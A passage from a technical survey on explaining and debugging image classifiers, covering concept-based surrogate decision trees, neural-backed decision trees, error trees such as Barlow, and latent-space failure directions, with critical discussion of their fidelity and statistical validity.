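Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020) ran into this problem with real concepts in *Now You See Me (CME)*. Their method, concept-based model extraction, approximates a network f by composing two functions, f(x) ≈ q(p(x)). The first, p, predicts concepts from the network's activations, using whichever layer works best for each concept. The second, q, is a decision tree or another simple model that predicts the network's output from those concepts.

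The first tests used networks that classified simple drawn figures by shape, or by shape and size. Fidelity was 100% on the first task and 99.3% on the second. Both tasks were easy because the classes were themselves concepts or combinations of concepts.

They then tried a network that recognised 200 bird species with 82.7% accuracy, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. Fidelity fell to 74.4%, and on a quarter of the test images the surrogate got at least four concepts wrong.

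Kazhdan and colleagues concluded that the bird network must also use information outside the 112 concepts. They compared it with a concept bottleneck model, which predicts the concepts first and then the species from those predictions alone. The bottleneck model reached 75.7% accuracy, seven points below the original network. But a simple linear model given the true concept labels reached 96.4%, so the concepts contain enough information to identify most birds, and errors in detecting them could explain the shortfall. The surrogate's yes/no answers also discard the strength of the evidence for each concept, which the original network can still use.

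The bottleneck model learned from the true labels, not from the network's outputs, but it still matched the original network on 77.5% of images, slightly more than the surrogate's 74%. The surrogate's fidelity is therefore weak evidence that it has captured how this particular network works.

Elshawi, Sherif and Sakr (2021), in *Towards Automated Concept-based Decision Tree Explanations for CNNs*, used clustering to replace most of the work of collecting concept labels. To explain one prediction, their method finds the 100 most similar images in a separate collection, cuts them into segments, and groups segments with similar activations into concepts. It then builds a tree for this neighbourhood of images only. In their example, the tree explains the label "coast" by the presence of "mountain" and "sea". It also shows that the smallest change that would alter the prediction is replacing "sea"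 with "tree", which makes it "snowy mountain".

At depth 10, these trees had a fidelity of 0.87, but Elshawi and colleagues measured it on the same images they had used to grow the trees. A tree of that depth can have up to 1,024 leaves, far more than the 100 images it has to fit. The trees also matched the network on 91% of the images they were meant to explain, which is stronger evidence because those images had not been used to grow them. In a test with 30 people, 85% of participants on average picked the method's top concept over three random ones as the main contributor to a prediction. But a person can guess that a road segment belongs with the label "street" without knowing anything about the network.

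All of these methods except the one for drawn figures detect concepts with linear classifiers. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, note that a network may represent a concept in a form that a flat boundary cannot separate. Their concept detector is therefore a copy of the layers after the chosen one, which starts with the same weights and is trained to recognise the concept instead of the class. They argue that if this copy cannot detect the concept, the original network could not have used it. This assumes that training succeeds whenever the copy is capable of detecting the concept. Detecting the concept is less informative, because a network can retain information about a concept without using it.

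Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili also explain why a tree can be better than a list of important concepts. Suppose symptoms A and B together justify a diagnosis, and so do C and D, but no other pair does. Unlike any weighted sum of the four symptoms, a tree can express this rule.

### Trees of object parts

*Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) changes the network itself to make its concepts easier to identify. A convolutional network contains filters, small pattern detectors that it applies at every position in an image. Filters in the later layers often respond to a mixture of parts and textures. Zhang and colleagues added a training penalty, called the filter loss, that pushes each filter to respond to a single part, at one place in the image, and to stay inactive when that part isn't visible. Training with this penalty requires no part labels. Each filter is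 then named after the part it responds to, such as "head".

For each image, they then calculated how much the class score y would change with the activation of each filter. This gives a linear approximation,

y ≈ g · x + b,

where x lists the strengths of the filters and g lists their weights for this image. The product of a filter's strength and its weight is the filter's contribution to the score. The weights differ between images, so a network might recognise a standing bird mainly by its head and a flying bird mainly by its wings.

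The tree groups images with similar weights. It starts with each training image of the category as a separate leaf directly below the root, then repeatedly merges two of the root's children under a new node. Each new node stores the average direction of its images' weights and drops the filters that matter least. Zhang and colleagues call the result a "decision mode". The algorithm chooses merges by their effect on

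E = [∏ P(xᵢ) / ∏ Q(xᵢ)] · exp(−β|V|),

where P(xᵢ) is the likelihood that the current tree assigns to image i belonging to the category, Q(xᵢ) is the same for the starting tree, and |V| is the number of modes directly below the root. The first factor rewards trees that still recognise the category, and the second rewards having fewer modes. Merging stops when E no longer rises.

For the VGG-16 network and a dataset of 30 animal categories, this left about five modes below the root on average, few enough for a person to read. Using only these modes, the tree recognised the categories with 94.4% accuracy, compared with 96.7% for the network. But the contributions it assigned to individual filters overlapped with the actual ones by only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all the networks and datasets, the overlap at this level ranged from 0.21 to 0.47. It rose to 0.65 at the hundredth level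 of the animal trees, where there were about 400 nodes. At the leaves the overlap was 1, but only because each leaf stores the weights of its own image.

The results look better for whole body parts. Zhang and colleagues removed the filters for each part of a bird and compared the change in the score with the tree's estimate. The average error was 1.3% of the average score. But their printed formula averages signed differences, so overestimates and underestimates could cancel out.

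This method is of limited use for debugging a deployed network, because the filter loss requires retraining and the tree describes the retrained network. The filter loss is also incompatible with the skip connections in residual networks such as ResNet50.

### Trees built from the final layer

*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap et al., 2020) builds a tree from the weights of the network's final layer, without concept detectors. The layer has a list of weights wₖ for each class k and scores the class by the inner product wₖ · x, where x is the image's embedding. A clustering algorithm pairs the classes with the most similar weights, then pairs the resulting groups, until one tree contains all the classes. Each inner node's weights are the average of the weights of the classes below it. At each node, the tree takes the inner product of x with each child's weights and converts the results into probabilities.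 As in a soft decision tree, multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the class at its end.

Suppose the scores are 6 for dog, 1 for cat, 4 for plane and 4 for ship, and the tree first separates the two animals from the two vehicles. Each node's score is the average of its classes' scores, because the inner product with an average equals the average of the inner products. The animal node therefore scores 3.5 and the vehicle node 4. A tree that followed only the higher-scoring branch would choose the vehicles and miss "dog". The neural-backed decision tree keeps both branches, giving the animals a probability of 0.38 and the vehicles 0.62. Dog gets almost all of the animals' probability and ends with 0.38, while plane and ship get 0.31 each, so the tree correctly predicts a dog.

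The "animal" node in the example only averages the scores for particular animals, with no separate test for fur or legs. Its name comes from WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns, and is the most specific category that covers all the classes below the node.

Wan and colleagues also retrained the network with an extra penalty for errors in the tree's predictions. For a network called ResNet18, the accuracies were:

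| Dataset | Original network | Tree without the extra penalty | Tree with the extra penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (10 classes) | 94.97% | 94.38% | 94.82% |
| CIFAR100 (100 classes) | 75.92% | 61.93% | 77.09% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 64.13% | 45.51% | 64.23% |

When the network is trained with the penalty to fit the tree, the tree is as accurate as the original network or nearly so. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a tree built on a stronger network reached 76.60%, compared with 77.23% for the network. Without the penalty, the tree loses 14 points on CIFAR100 and almost 19 on TinyImageNet, so a tree taken directly from an ordinary network with many classes is a poor substitute for that network.

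The tree can help find questionable labels. If a network's confidence is high at every decision on a path except one, the image may contain two objects that should both be labeled. Wan and colleagues ranked ImageNet images by how uneven this confidence was and judged about half of the top examples they displayed to be ambiguous.

In more recent designs, the tree also makes the decision. *ConceptTree* (2026) uses a tree of depth 7 over learned concepts to choose a robot's next skill from camera images. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) describes an image classifier with a small set of concepts at each node and a single path to each class. These trees do not approximate another model's decisions, so they cannot get them wrong, but their concepts can still have misleading names.

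### Does a node mean what its label says?

Wan and colleagues treated the nodes' WordNet names as hypotheses and tested them on classes the network had never seen. If a node separates animals from vehicles, it should send an elephant to the animal side even though the training data contained no elephants. For one accurate CIFAR10 network, between 80% and 95% of unseen animals and vehicles went to the correct side. For a weaker network tested on a broader selection of 71 classes, the figure was 74.8%.

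Other names did worse. A node labelled "placental vs. vertebrate" was right 54.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between two equally common answers. The label also makes little sense, because placental mammals are vertebrates.

The test can also reveal what a node responds to instead of the concept it is named after. When Wan and colleagues gave a tree pictures of seashores without ships, it classified 88% of them as vehicles with blue surroundings, mostly as "ship". The network had evidently learned a spurious correlation between water and ships, which the name "vehicle" would have hidden.

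Less accurate networks can produce groups with no obvious meaning. A network with 93.6% accuracy on CIFAR10 grouped airplanes, cats and frogs together, while one with 97.6% accuracy separated all the animals from all the vehicles. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to accuracy. If they are right, these trees are hardest to read when the network is inaccurate and debugging is most needed.

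Several of the same researchers returned to the problem in *SegNBDT* (Wan, Ho and colleagues, 2020), a paper on segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in an image. They concede that the original trees offer "only hypothesized decision rules" because nothing ties the rules to the input. A node that separates cars from people could detect cars and default to "person", or detect people and default to "car", and the tree would look the same.

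To find out what a node uses, they scrambled the pixels of one type of object part at a time, such as wheels, and measured how much the node's accuracy fell. They didn't black out the parts because that leaves a wheel-shaped hole, for example, which the network can still recognise. Scrambling gives better evidence than a WordNet name because it measures the effect of changing the input, but it requires images in which someone has outlined the parts. The resulting trees scored two to four points below the original networks on three segmentation benchmarks.

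Newer methods find concepts automatically, as directions in the latent space, and assign each an importance for each class. They usually produce a list rather than a tree, but the same doubt applies to their labels and scores. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested whether the lists account for the network's output. Their measure, SURF, multiplies the strength of each concept in an image by its stated importance and adds up the results to get a score for each class. It then compares these scores, and the probabilities they imply, with the network's own. The probability error is

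½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|,

where pᵢ is the network's probability for class i and p̂ᵢ is the one from the explanation. This is the share of the total probability that the explanation assigns to the wrong classes.

Kumar and Ahuja first checked the measure on explanations whose quality they knew. When they used the network's own final-layer weights as the explanation, the error was 0, as it should be. When they replaced the importances with random numbers, the error rose to 0.862. But the explanation still picked the same top class as the network for 97.5% of images, so an explanation can have high fidelity even when its importances are meaningless.

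They then tested seven methods on a ResNet50 trained to recognise the objects in Caltech-101, allowing each method five concepts per class:

| Method | Probability error | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| C-SHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |

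Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even the best, a sparse autoencoder (a network that describes each embedding with a few active features out of many), misplaced about a fifth of the probability. The methods also ranked the classes poorly, so the problem was not only the scale of the scores, which affects the probabilities but not the ranking. The correlation with the network's ranking was 0.366 for the sparse autoencoder and below 0.15 for the others. This matters for debugging because the runners-up show which classes the network is close to confusing. SURF covers only the final layer, so it doesn't show how well concepts describe the earlier ones.

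*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) examined an earlier step, the detection of the concepts themselves. The team took 40 photographs of the retina, ten from each of four public datasets, and looked for three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. MedSAM outlined the concepts in the image, and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, answered a fixed written prompt about them. The team divided each photograph into about seven regions, blacked out 50 combinations of these, and recorded how the two systems' responses changed. They trained a surrogate to predict the changes from the list of hidden regions.

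The surrogate accounted for 85% of the variation in MedSAM's responses on average and 51% of the variation in the language model's. MedSAM's more predictable responses were not always medically sensible. For lesions in one dataset, the surrogate accounted for 93% of the variation, but the regions it marked as important matched the medically relevant ones worse than chance (AUC 0.27).

The language model did better than MedSAM on another test, which measured whether hiding more of a concept changed the response more. For blood vessels, the correlation was 0.58 to 0.71 across the four datasets, compared with 0.13 to 0.50 for MedSAM. When the team added an unrelated hospital logo to the photographs, MedSAM's new explanations for blood vessels overlapped with the original ones by only 0.25 to 0.43, where 1 would mean no change.

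Forty images are too few to rank the two systems, and Mollapour and colleagues acknowledge that black patches can create patterns that no real retina would show. The paper's figures for how well the language model locates concepts are also unreliable, since six are identical to figures it reports elsewhere for a different measure and dataset. The audit included no diagnostic classifier, so it cannot show whether any diagnosis depends on these concepts. But a tree built on MedSAM's outputs could have a node labelled "blood vessels" whose output changes when someone adds a logo to the image.

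## Can a decision tree describe where a network fails?

A surrogate tree can match a network closely and still miss many of its mistakes. An error tree is instead trained only to predict whether the network is right or wrong on each input. Its tests separate the inputs the network tends to get wrong from the rest, and the path to a leaf with many errors describes an error slice.

Such a tree needs features that people can understand. For images, an earlier system called Pandora grows its tree from clusters that people and machines have described, so it depends on the clustering to find meaningful groups, according to *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021). *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) introduced Barlow, which takes its features from a neural network instead.

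### How Barlow grows the tree

Barlow uses two networks: the one under inspection and a second one that supplies the features. In the main experiments both were ResNet50 classifiers trained on ImageNet, but the second had gone through adversarial training. This kind of training looks for the small change to each image that raises the network's loss the most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed image:

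min_θ E[ max ℓ(h_θ(x′), y) ], with the maximum over all x′ for which ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ρ.

Here h_θ is the network with weights θ, x′ is an altered version of image x, and ρ limits the size of the change (Singla and colleagues used ρ = 3). A network trained this way is called robust, and its features are easier to picture than those of an ordinary network. If a program alters an image to increase one number in a robust network's embedding, recognisable shapes appear, whereas the changes for an ordinary network tend to be noisy or invisible.

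The robust network's embedding has about 2,000 numbers, each a candidate feature. Barlow first groups the images by either their true class, which shows what the network misses, such as purses it mistakes for something else, or their predicted class, which shows its false alarms.

In the chest X-ray example, if the missed collapsed lungs without drains balanced out the false alarms with drains, the error rate could be the same with and without drains. A tree grown on all the X-rays would then show no link between drains and errors, though the link would be obvious among X-rays of collapsed lungs alone.

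Within each group, Barlow keeps the 20 features that have the most mutual information with failure. For a feature F and an error indicator E (1 if the network is wrong, 0 if it is right), this is

I(F; E) = H(E) − H(E | F),

where H measures uncertainty. The mutual information is therefore the amount by which knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about whether the network fails. Barlow then grows a tree of depth three at most and reads the paths as rules. It reports a path only if the leaf's error rate exceeds the group's overall rate by a chosen margin and the leaf contains a large enough share of the group's errors.

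### How a feature gets its name

A reader can't tell what a rule such as "feature 1456 is below 0.3641" means, so Barlow illustrates each feature with the images that activate it most. These are often ambiguous. Several photographs of a coast, for example, may all contain sky, water and ground, so Barlow adds a heatmap to show where in each image the feature is active. It makes the heatmap from the layer just before the embedding because that layer still records positions.

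The third kind of picture is an altered image, which Singla and colleagues call a feature attack. A program changes the pixels in 500 small steps, each of which increases the feature. In one example, the heatmaps highlighted a monkey's body in one photograph, its tail in another and its face in a third. The altered images exaggerated the limbs and tail, which suggested that the feature responded to them.

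Singla and colleagues tested these pictures on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each of the two groupings, they chose 60 classes with high, middling and low error rates and took ten features per class, making 1,200 features in all. About five workers described each feature, and 312 people gave 5,971 answers in total. More than 800 features had average ratings above 3 for both ease of understanding and confidence. When asked which pictures helped most, workers chose the heatmaps in 43% of answers, the altered images in 18% and both in 32%.

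Workers' confidence in their descriptions does not show that they saw the same thing. They described one feature, which the paper lists as easy to describe, as "tube or human", "glowing faces" and "square face". Singla and colleagues measured agreement by the cosine similarity between word embeddings of the descriptions. For the longer descriptions, the average scores work out to 0.419 for the five features they list as easy and 0.418 for the five they list as difficult. Ten features are too few to settle whether workers agree more about features that are easy to describe, but these ten give no sign that they do.

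### Measuring how well a tree isolates errors

Let S be all the images in a group and C the images in one leaf. Barlow uses these measures:

- The error rate, ER(C), is the fraction of images in C that the network gets wrong.
- The error coverage, EC(C), is the fraction of all errors in S that fall in C.
- The base error rate, BER, is ER(S), the error rate of the whole group.
- The importance value of a leaf is ER(C) × EC(C).
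- The average leaf error rate, ALER, is the sum of the importance values over all leaves.

Suppose the network gets 200 of 1,000 images wrong, and a tree splits them into leaves of 220 and 780 images with 100 errors each. The error rates are 0.455 and 0.128, and each leaf has a coverage of 0.5. Then

ALER = 0.455 × 0.5 + 0.128 × 0.5 = 0.291,

compared with a base rate of 0.2. Ordinary measures of a classifier would rate this tree as useless. Neither leaf has an error rate above one half, so the tree would predict "correct" for every image and catch no errors. But the smaller leaf has more than twice the base error rate, which is worth knowing.

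At least one leaf must have an error rate at least as high as the ALER. Every error falls in exactly one leaf, so the coverages add up to 1 and the ALER is a weighted average of the leaf error rates, which cannot exceed the largest of them. In the example, the ALER is 0.291, and the smaller leaf has an error rate at least that high.

This guarantee doesn't specify how many images the leaf contains. The ALER also favours larger trees. It equals the base rate plus the size-weighted variance of the leaf error rates divided by the base rate, which here is 0.2 + 0.0183/0.2. Splitting a leaf can raise this variance but never lower it, and a tree with one image per leaf would have a perfect ALER of 1. Singla and colleagues found that trees of depth three scored higher than trees of depth one, but some increase was inevitable.

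### Purses without buckles

The ordinary network had a base error rate of 0.3085 on purses. Barlow's best rule selected images in which feature 1456 was below 0.3641, and the pictures suggested that this feature responds to buckles. The selected images had an error rate of 0.4179 and a coverage of 0.6409. The tree's ALER was 0.3433.

ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, so these figures correspond to roughly 401 errors. About 615 purses had no strong sign of a buckle, and the network got 257 of them (42%) wrong. It got 144 of the other 685 (21%) wrong. The network missed purses about twice as often when the buckle feature was weak, although it still recognised most of those purses.

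Some of the other rules for the same network were:

| Grouping | Class | Condition, as named from the pictures | Base error rate | Leaf error rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class | Tiger cat | No close-up of the face | 49.7% | 87.5% | 44.6% |
| True class | Hog | No pinkish animal | 33.2% | 68.4% | 78.4% |
| True class | Maillot (a swimsuit) | Water | 65.9% | 75.6% | 48.2% |
| Predicted class | Rhodesian ridgeback | No dog collar | 20.9% | 31.8% | 45.6% |
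| Predicted class | Syringe | No measurement marks | 20.2% | 35.2% | 48.9% |

To measure how often Barlow finds a substantial rule, Singla and colleagues took the leaf with the highest importance value in each class. They counted it as valid if its error rate was more than ten percentage points above the base rate and it covered more than 20% of the errors. With images grouped by true class, 59.6% of the 1,000 classes had a valid leaf at depth one and 90.0% at depth three. Grouping by predicted class gave 21.1% and 64.9%.

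All these figures come from the network's training images, because the ImageNet validation set has only 50 images per class. The error rates and the rules may differ on new photographs.

### What engineers made of the trees

Singla and colleagues also showed Barlow to 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft in one-hour sessions. Each participant used a tree of depth two to examine two groups of images, as if preparing a network for release. The first group came from a set whose features crowd workers had found easy to describe, and the second was random. All 14 could describe the features of at least one group, and ten could describe those of both. The other four struggled with features that mixed concepts, such as sky and wires, or could not see how a feature's strength related to its appearance.

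Participants often judged that a feature was irrelevant to the task. One remarked that a feature linked to errors on seat belts "looks like a hair detector". They most often proposed collecting more varied data. Participants rated the method favourably, but the study did not test whether their proposals would have reduced the errors, or whether participants would have done as well by just looking through the misclassified images.

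Microsoft has since built an error tree into its Responsible AI dashboard, which works on tables of named features. According to Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models*, the colour of each node shows the error rate and its fill level shows the coverage. In a case study from Microsoft's *Responsible AI Mitigations and Tracker*, the dashboard showed that a model's error rate was 21.1% overall but 38.9% for married people. Such a rule uses a feature that already has a name, so it avoids the naming problem that Barlow has with photographs.

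### Splits that arise by chance

A search through thousands of possible splits will find some that separate errors from correct predictions by luck. Barlow adds to this problem by measuring a leaf's error rate on the same images that it used to grow the tree. Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining*, recommend finding the groups with one part of the data and measuring their error rates on another. Their own tree chooses the split with the highest value of

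s = (μ_L − μ_R)² / Var(μ_L − μ_R),

where μ_L and μ_R are the model's average performance on the two sides and Var is the estimated variance of the difference. If the model performs equally well on both sides, a split chosen in advance exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

The purse rule has an s of about 68. Trying every threshold on 2,000 features would rarely produce a value above 35 by chance, so the link between the buckle feature and errors is almost certainly real in these images. With 50 images per class, chance splits would be a much bigger concern.

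Newer error trees build a statistical test into the search. Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, sorts the inputs by a feature, such as age, and keeps a running total of the model's errors:

W(t) = [1 / (σ√n)] × Σ (Rᵢ − R̄), summed over the first fraction t of the n inputs,

where Rᵢ is the prediction minus the true value, R̄ is the average of these differences and σ is their standard deviation. If the errors have nothing to do with age, the total wanders around zero. If the model overestimates for young people and underestimates for old people, it climbs and then falls back. The tree splits where W is furthest from zero, provided that the distance exceeds a critical value (1.358 for a single test at the 5% level). A second test looks for groups in which the errors are more variable.

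Debelak tested the method on simulated scores with five yes/no features. When none of the features affected the errors, the method raised a false alarm in 2.0% to 4.6% of datasets. When one of them shifted the errors by 0.2 points, it found a difference in 93.5% of datasets with 500 cases. A version that tested significance by repeatedly shuffling group memberships found one in only 9.0%. SliceLine, a slice-finding method that searches combinations of categories, found nothing at its default setting. At a more sensitive setting, it raised false alarms in 94.3% of datasets with 100 cases.

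Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, use a similar tree for models that predict medical risk. They found that the performance of six models of the risk of death after a heart attack varied with age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure. They warn that estimates from small leaves can be unstable, and recommend checking whether the pattern persists as more of the small leaves are excluded.

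If a model correctly identifies a patient as high-risk and doctors then treat the patient successfully, the prediction will look too pessimistic. To decide what counts as an error, Neher and Wolfson therefore compare each prediction with an estimate of what would have happened without treatment.

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) groups test questions by skill instead of searching for splits that separate errors. It has a language model describe the skill that each question requires, then repeatedly clusters the descriptions into a tree. After building the tree, it tests whether the accuracy at each node is significantly below a chosen threshold. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini (a model from 2024) scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on using trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships. Because the tree is built without using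 the errors, it cannot fit chance patterns in them, but testing many nodes can still produce false alarms, and Zeng and colleagues do not correct for this directly. The tree will also miss a weakness that is spread across skills, such as trouble with long questions.

### Slices that a shallow tree misses

Barlow's trees are shallow because people have trouble keeping many conditions in mind. A tree of depth three has at most eight leaves, and each rule has at most three conditions. The coverage threshold also excludes small slices. At a threshold of 20%, a rule for purses must account for more than 80 of the 401 errors. If the network failed on all 50 purses photographed from behind in dim light, that slice would be too small to report.

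Lowering the threshold would not always help, because Barlow may already have discarded the relevant features. It selects its 20 features one at a time, so it can discard two that matter only in combination. Suppose a network fails on small purses against dark backgrounds and on large purses against light ones, and all four combinations of size and background are equally common. Size and background would then each have zero mutual information with failure when considered alone.

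*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) points out two further problems. After a tree splits on one feature at the root, it has difficulty finding slices defined by another feature alone, because every later rule includes a condition on the first. A tree also puts each input in exactly one leaf, so it can find at most one of two overlapping slices.

Trees can find failures that depend on combinations of features if they affect enough cases. In one of Debelak's simulations, a model for scoring essays penalised only boys who wrote on one of two topics, and the tree detected this in all 200 datasets of 800 essays. But small groups are hard to detect even when a single feature defines them. With 500 cases and a shift of 0.25 points, Debelak's test found a group of 100 in 90.8% of datasets and a group of 50 in only 31.5%.

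### Why a rule is not yet a cause

The buckle rule shows that the network fails more often on purses without visible buckles, but not that the missing buckle causes the failures. These purses may also be softer, or more often photographed on someone's arm. Singla and colleagues distinguish spurious correlations, such as food on a plate, from features that belong to the object but receive too much weight, such as a buckle on a purse. A tree cannot tell these two kinds of feature apart or show that the network uses either. To test whether the network uses the buckle, one would have to hide the buckles in the photographs and see whether its predictions changed.

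Debelak's simulations show that a tree can easily identify the wrong feature. In one, the model penalised essays on a particular topic, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. The test always detected a difference in performance, but it identified the topic as the source in only 66% of datasets.

Another difficulty with Barlow is that its features come from a different network from the one it inspects. Singla and colleagues say these features may be attributes of the data rather than part of what the inspected network represents. When they inspected the robust network with its own features, grouping images by true class, 97.7% of classes had a valid leaf at depth one, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary network. The features evidently describe the robust network's failures better than the ordinary network's.

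However, the rules depend on the network under inspection. For purses, the best rule involved buckles for the ordinary network and strings for the robust one. The images and candidate features were the same, so the difference must come from the two networks' errors.

*CB-SLICE* argues that explanations taken from auxiliary language models are disconnected from how the inspected model reaches its decisions. The same objection applies to Barlow's second network. *CB-SLICE* works on concept bottleneck models, a structure most networks do not have. In these models, it can switch a predicted concept on or off and measure how much the class prediction changes, which gives direct evidence that the model uses the concept.

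Another approach is to make each node of the tree an experiment on the model. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) studied four models that answer questions about photographs, such as where an actor was born. They first check whether the model recognises the person, by asking about the right name and three wrong ones. If it does but still answers the original question wrongly, they ask again with the person's name in the question. A correct answer then means the model can produce the fact but failed to do so from the picture. If the answer is still wrong, they label the fact unknown to the model.

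Unknown facts were usually the largest category. They accounted for 51% to 64% of questions about plants and animals, depending on the model, and about 37% of questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. In a further 13% to 21% of cases, naming the subject was enough to get the right answer.

Vo and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to predict the type of failure from the model's internal activations, and had GPT-5 supply a matching remedy. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. The largest share of the gain usually came from cases where GPT-5 provided relevant facts, so the gain doesn't measure how accurate the diagnoses were.

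These tests change the input and observe the result, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. Vo and colleagues still caution against treating the labels as true causes. For example, a model that recognises a subject only vaguely may pass the first test without knowing enough to answer the question. Vo and colleagues also designed the tree by hand, so unlike Barlow, it can only sort failures into types they had already thought of.

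## What can a linear classifier on an embedding reveal, and can it guide repair?

An error tree tests one feature at a time, while a linear classifier weighs all the numbers in an embedding together. If a network's mistakes have something in common, such as a missing chest drain, the misclassified images should tend to lie on one side of the latent space, and a linear classifier can learn which side. Otherwise, the classifier should predict mistakes on new images no better than guessing would.

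Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, used this idea both to find errors and to correct them. Their algorithm trains a simple model, the auditor, to predict the residual f(x) − y from an embedding of x, where f(x) is the probability that the network outputs and y is the true label, 0 or 1. The auditor's output h(x) is useful if it still tracks the residual on new data, so the algorithm checks whether

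E[h(x) · (f(x) − y)] > α.

If so, it lowers f(x) where h is positive and raises it where h is negative, in proportion to e^(−ηh(x)), where η sets the step size. It then audits the corrected predictions and repeats until an audit finds nothing above α. The algorithm needs the network's outputs but not its weights.

Kim and colleagues tried this on a network that classified faces as male or female. The auditor had no labels for skin colour, but the embedding it used preserved some information about skin colour. In the first round, the three test images with the highest scores were all of women, both black and white. In the second round, after one correction, the top three were all of dark-skinned women. By the end, the error rate for dark-skinned women had fallen from 39.8% to 12.5%.

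On a larger set of faces, the correction lowered the error rate for women from 23.1% to 11.3% but raised it for men from 0.7% to 3.2%. Kim and colleagues prove a "do-no-harm" guarantee, but it only limits a group's new error rate to three times the old one plus a small allowance, so a rise like this is possible. They report that the overall error rate fell from 5.4% to 4.1%. But men made up 79% of these faces, so the figures for men and women imply an overall rate of 4.9% after the correction.

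### Failures as a direction

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, turned the auditor into a tool for describing faults. They first run the trained network on held-out images and record cᵢ = 1 for each image it gets right and cᵢ = −1 for each one it gets wrong. They embed the same images with CLIP. For each class, they then train a linear support vector machine (SVM) to predict cᵢ from the embedding xᵢ. An SVM is a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two groups. It chooses the weights w and the offset b that minimise

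½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − cᵢ(w · xᵢ + b)).

The first term favours a wide gap. The second penalises images that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and C sets the balance between the two.

The result gives every image a decision value,

h(x) = w · x + b,

which is negative if the SVM expects the network to be wrong. The vector w is normal to the boundary, meaning at right angles to it, so moving through the latent space along −w leads towards the images that the network finds hardest. Jain and colleagues call this the direction of the failure.

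An SVM can always find some direction, so Jain and colleagues also measure how well it predicts errors on images it was not trained on. They split the held-out images in two, train on each half and test on the other. The score is the balanced accuracy, with the network's right and wrong predictions as the two classes, so an SVM that always predicted "right" would score only 50%. The score rose when they trained networks on data with stronger spurious correlations, so it can measure how serious a fault is.

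### Scoring captions

Because CLIP embeds phrases in the same space as images, the SVM can also score captions. Jain and colleagues start with a reference caption that fits every image in the class, such as "a photo of a person", and a list of more specific candidates. If r and c are the embeddings of the reference and a candidate, they compute

ĉ = (c − r) / ‖c − r‖

and score the candidate by h(ĉ). The most negative score marks the caption for the hardest images. (One formula in the appendix selects the highest score instead, which contradicts the rest of the paper.)

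Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and the SVM for the class "old" has w = (1, 0) and b = 0, so images with a smaller first number are harder. Let the reference caption's embedding be r = (0.6, 0.8).

| Candidate caption | c | c − r | ĉ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a man" | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.2, −0.2) | (0.71, −0.71) | 0.71 |
| "a photo of a woman" | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−1.2, 0) | (−1, 0) | −1 |
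| "a photo of a woman on a stage" | (−0.96, 0.28) | (−1.56, −0.52) | (−0.95, −0.32) | −0.95 |

If we scored c itself, the woman on a stage would come first, with −0.96 against −0.6. Subtracting r lowers both scores equally, so the order changes only when we divide by the length. This happens because the whole difference between "woman" and the reference lies along the failure direction, while part of what "on a stage" adds is unrelated to the failures.

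The method can only choose from the captions on its list. For faces, Jain and colleagues combined words such as "old" and "woman" with phrases such as "who is wearing eyeglasses". A fault that none of these combinations describes would get a misleading caption.

### What the directions found

The first test used CelebA, a large collection of face photographs, with the labels "old" and "young". Jain and colleagues selected the training images so that old men outnumbered old women four to one, and young women outnumbered young men by the same ratio. Old women and young men made up 33% of the test data but 89% of the images that the SVMs flagged as likely errors. Domino and ranking the images by the network's confidence both identified these groups less consistently.

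These SVMs were trained on held-out data with equal numbers of each group, which few real projects would have. When the held-out data had the same imbalance as the training data, the SVMs still found the gender pattern and did better than confidence.

The captions were less exact. The top one for errors on old faces was "a photo of a young woman who has an oval face". The gender is right, but "young" contradicts the label. The network may also have struggled with old people who look young for their age, and the SVM would have to combine both kinds of error in a single direction.

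The second test concerned rare subgroups. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs grouped into 20 superclasses, such as "aquatic mammals", each with five subclasses. Jain and colleagues removed 75% of the training images of one subclass in each superclass, for example beavers, and trained a network to recognise the superclasses. The caption for the reduced subclass ranked first for 16 of the 20 superclasses (80%) and in the top two for 19 (95%). Guessing would give 20% and 40%, because the only candidates were the five subclass names. They had also made the test easier by choosing the subclasses on which an earlier network already did worst.

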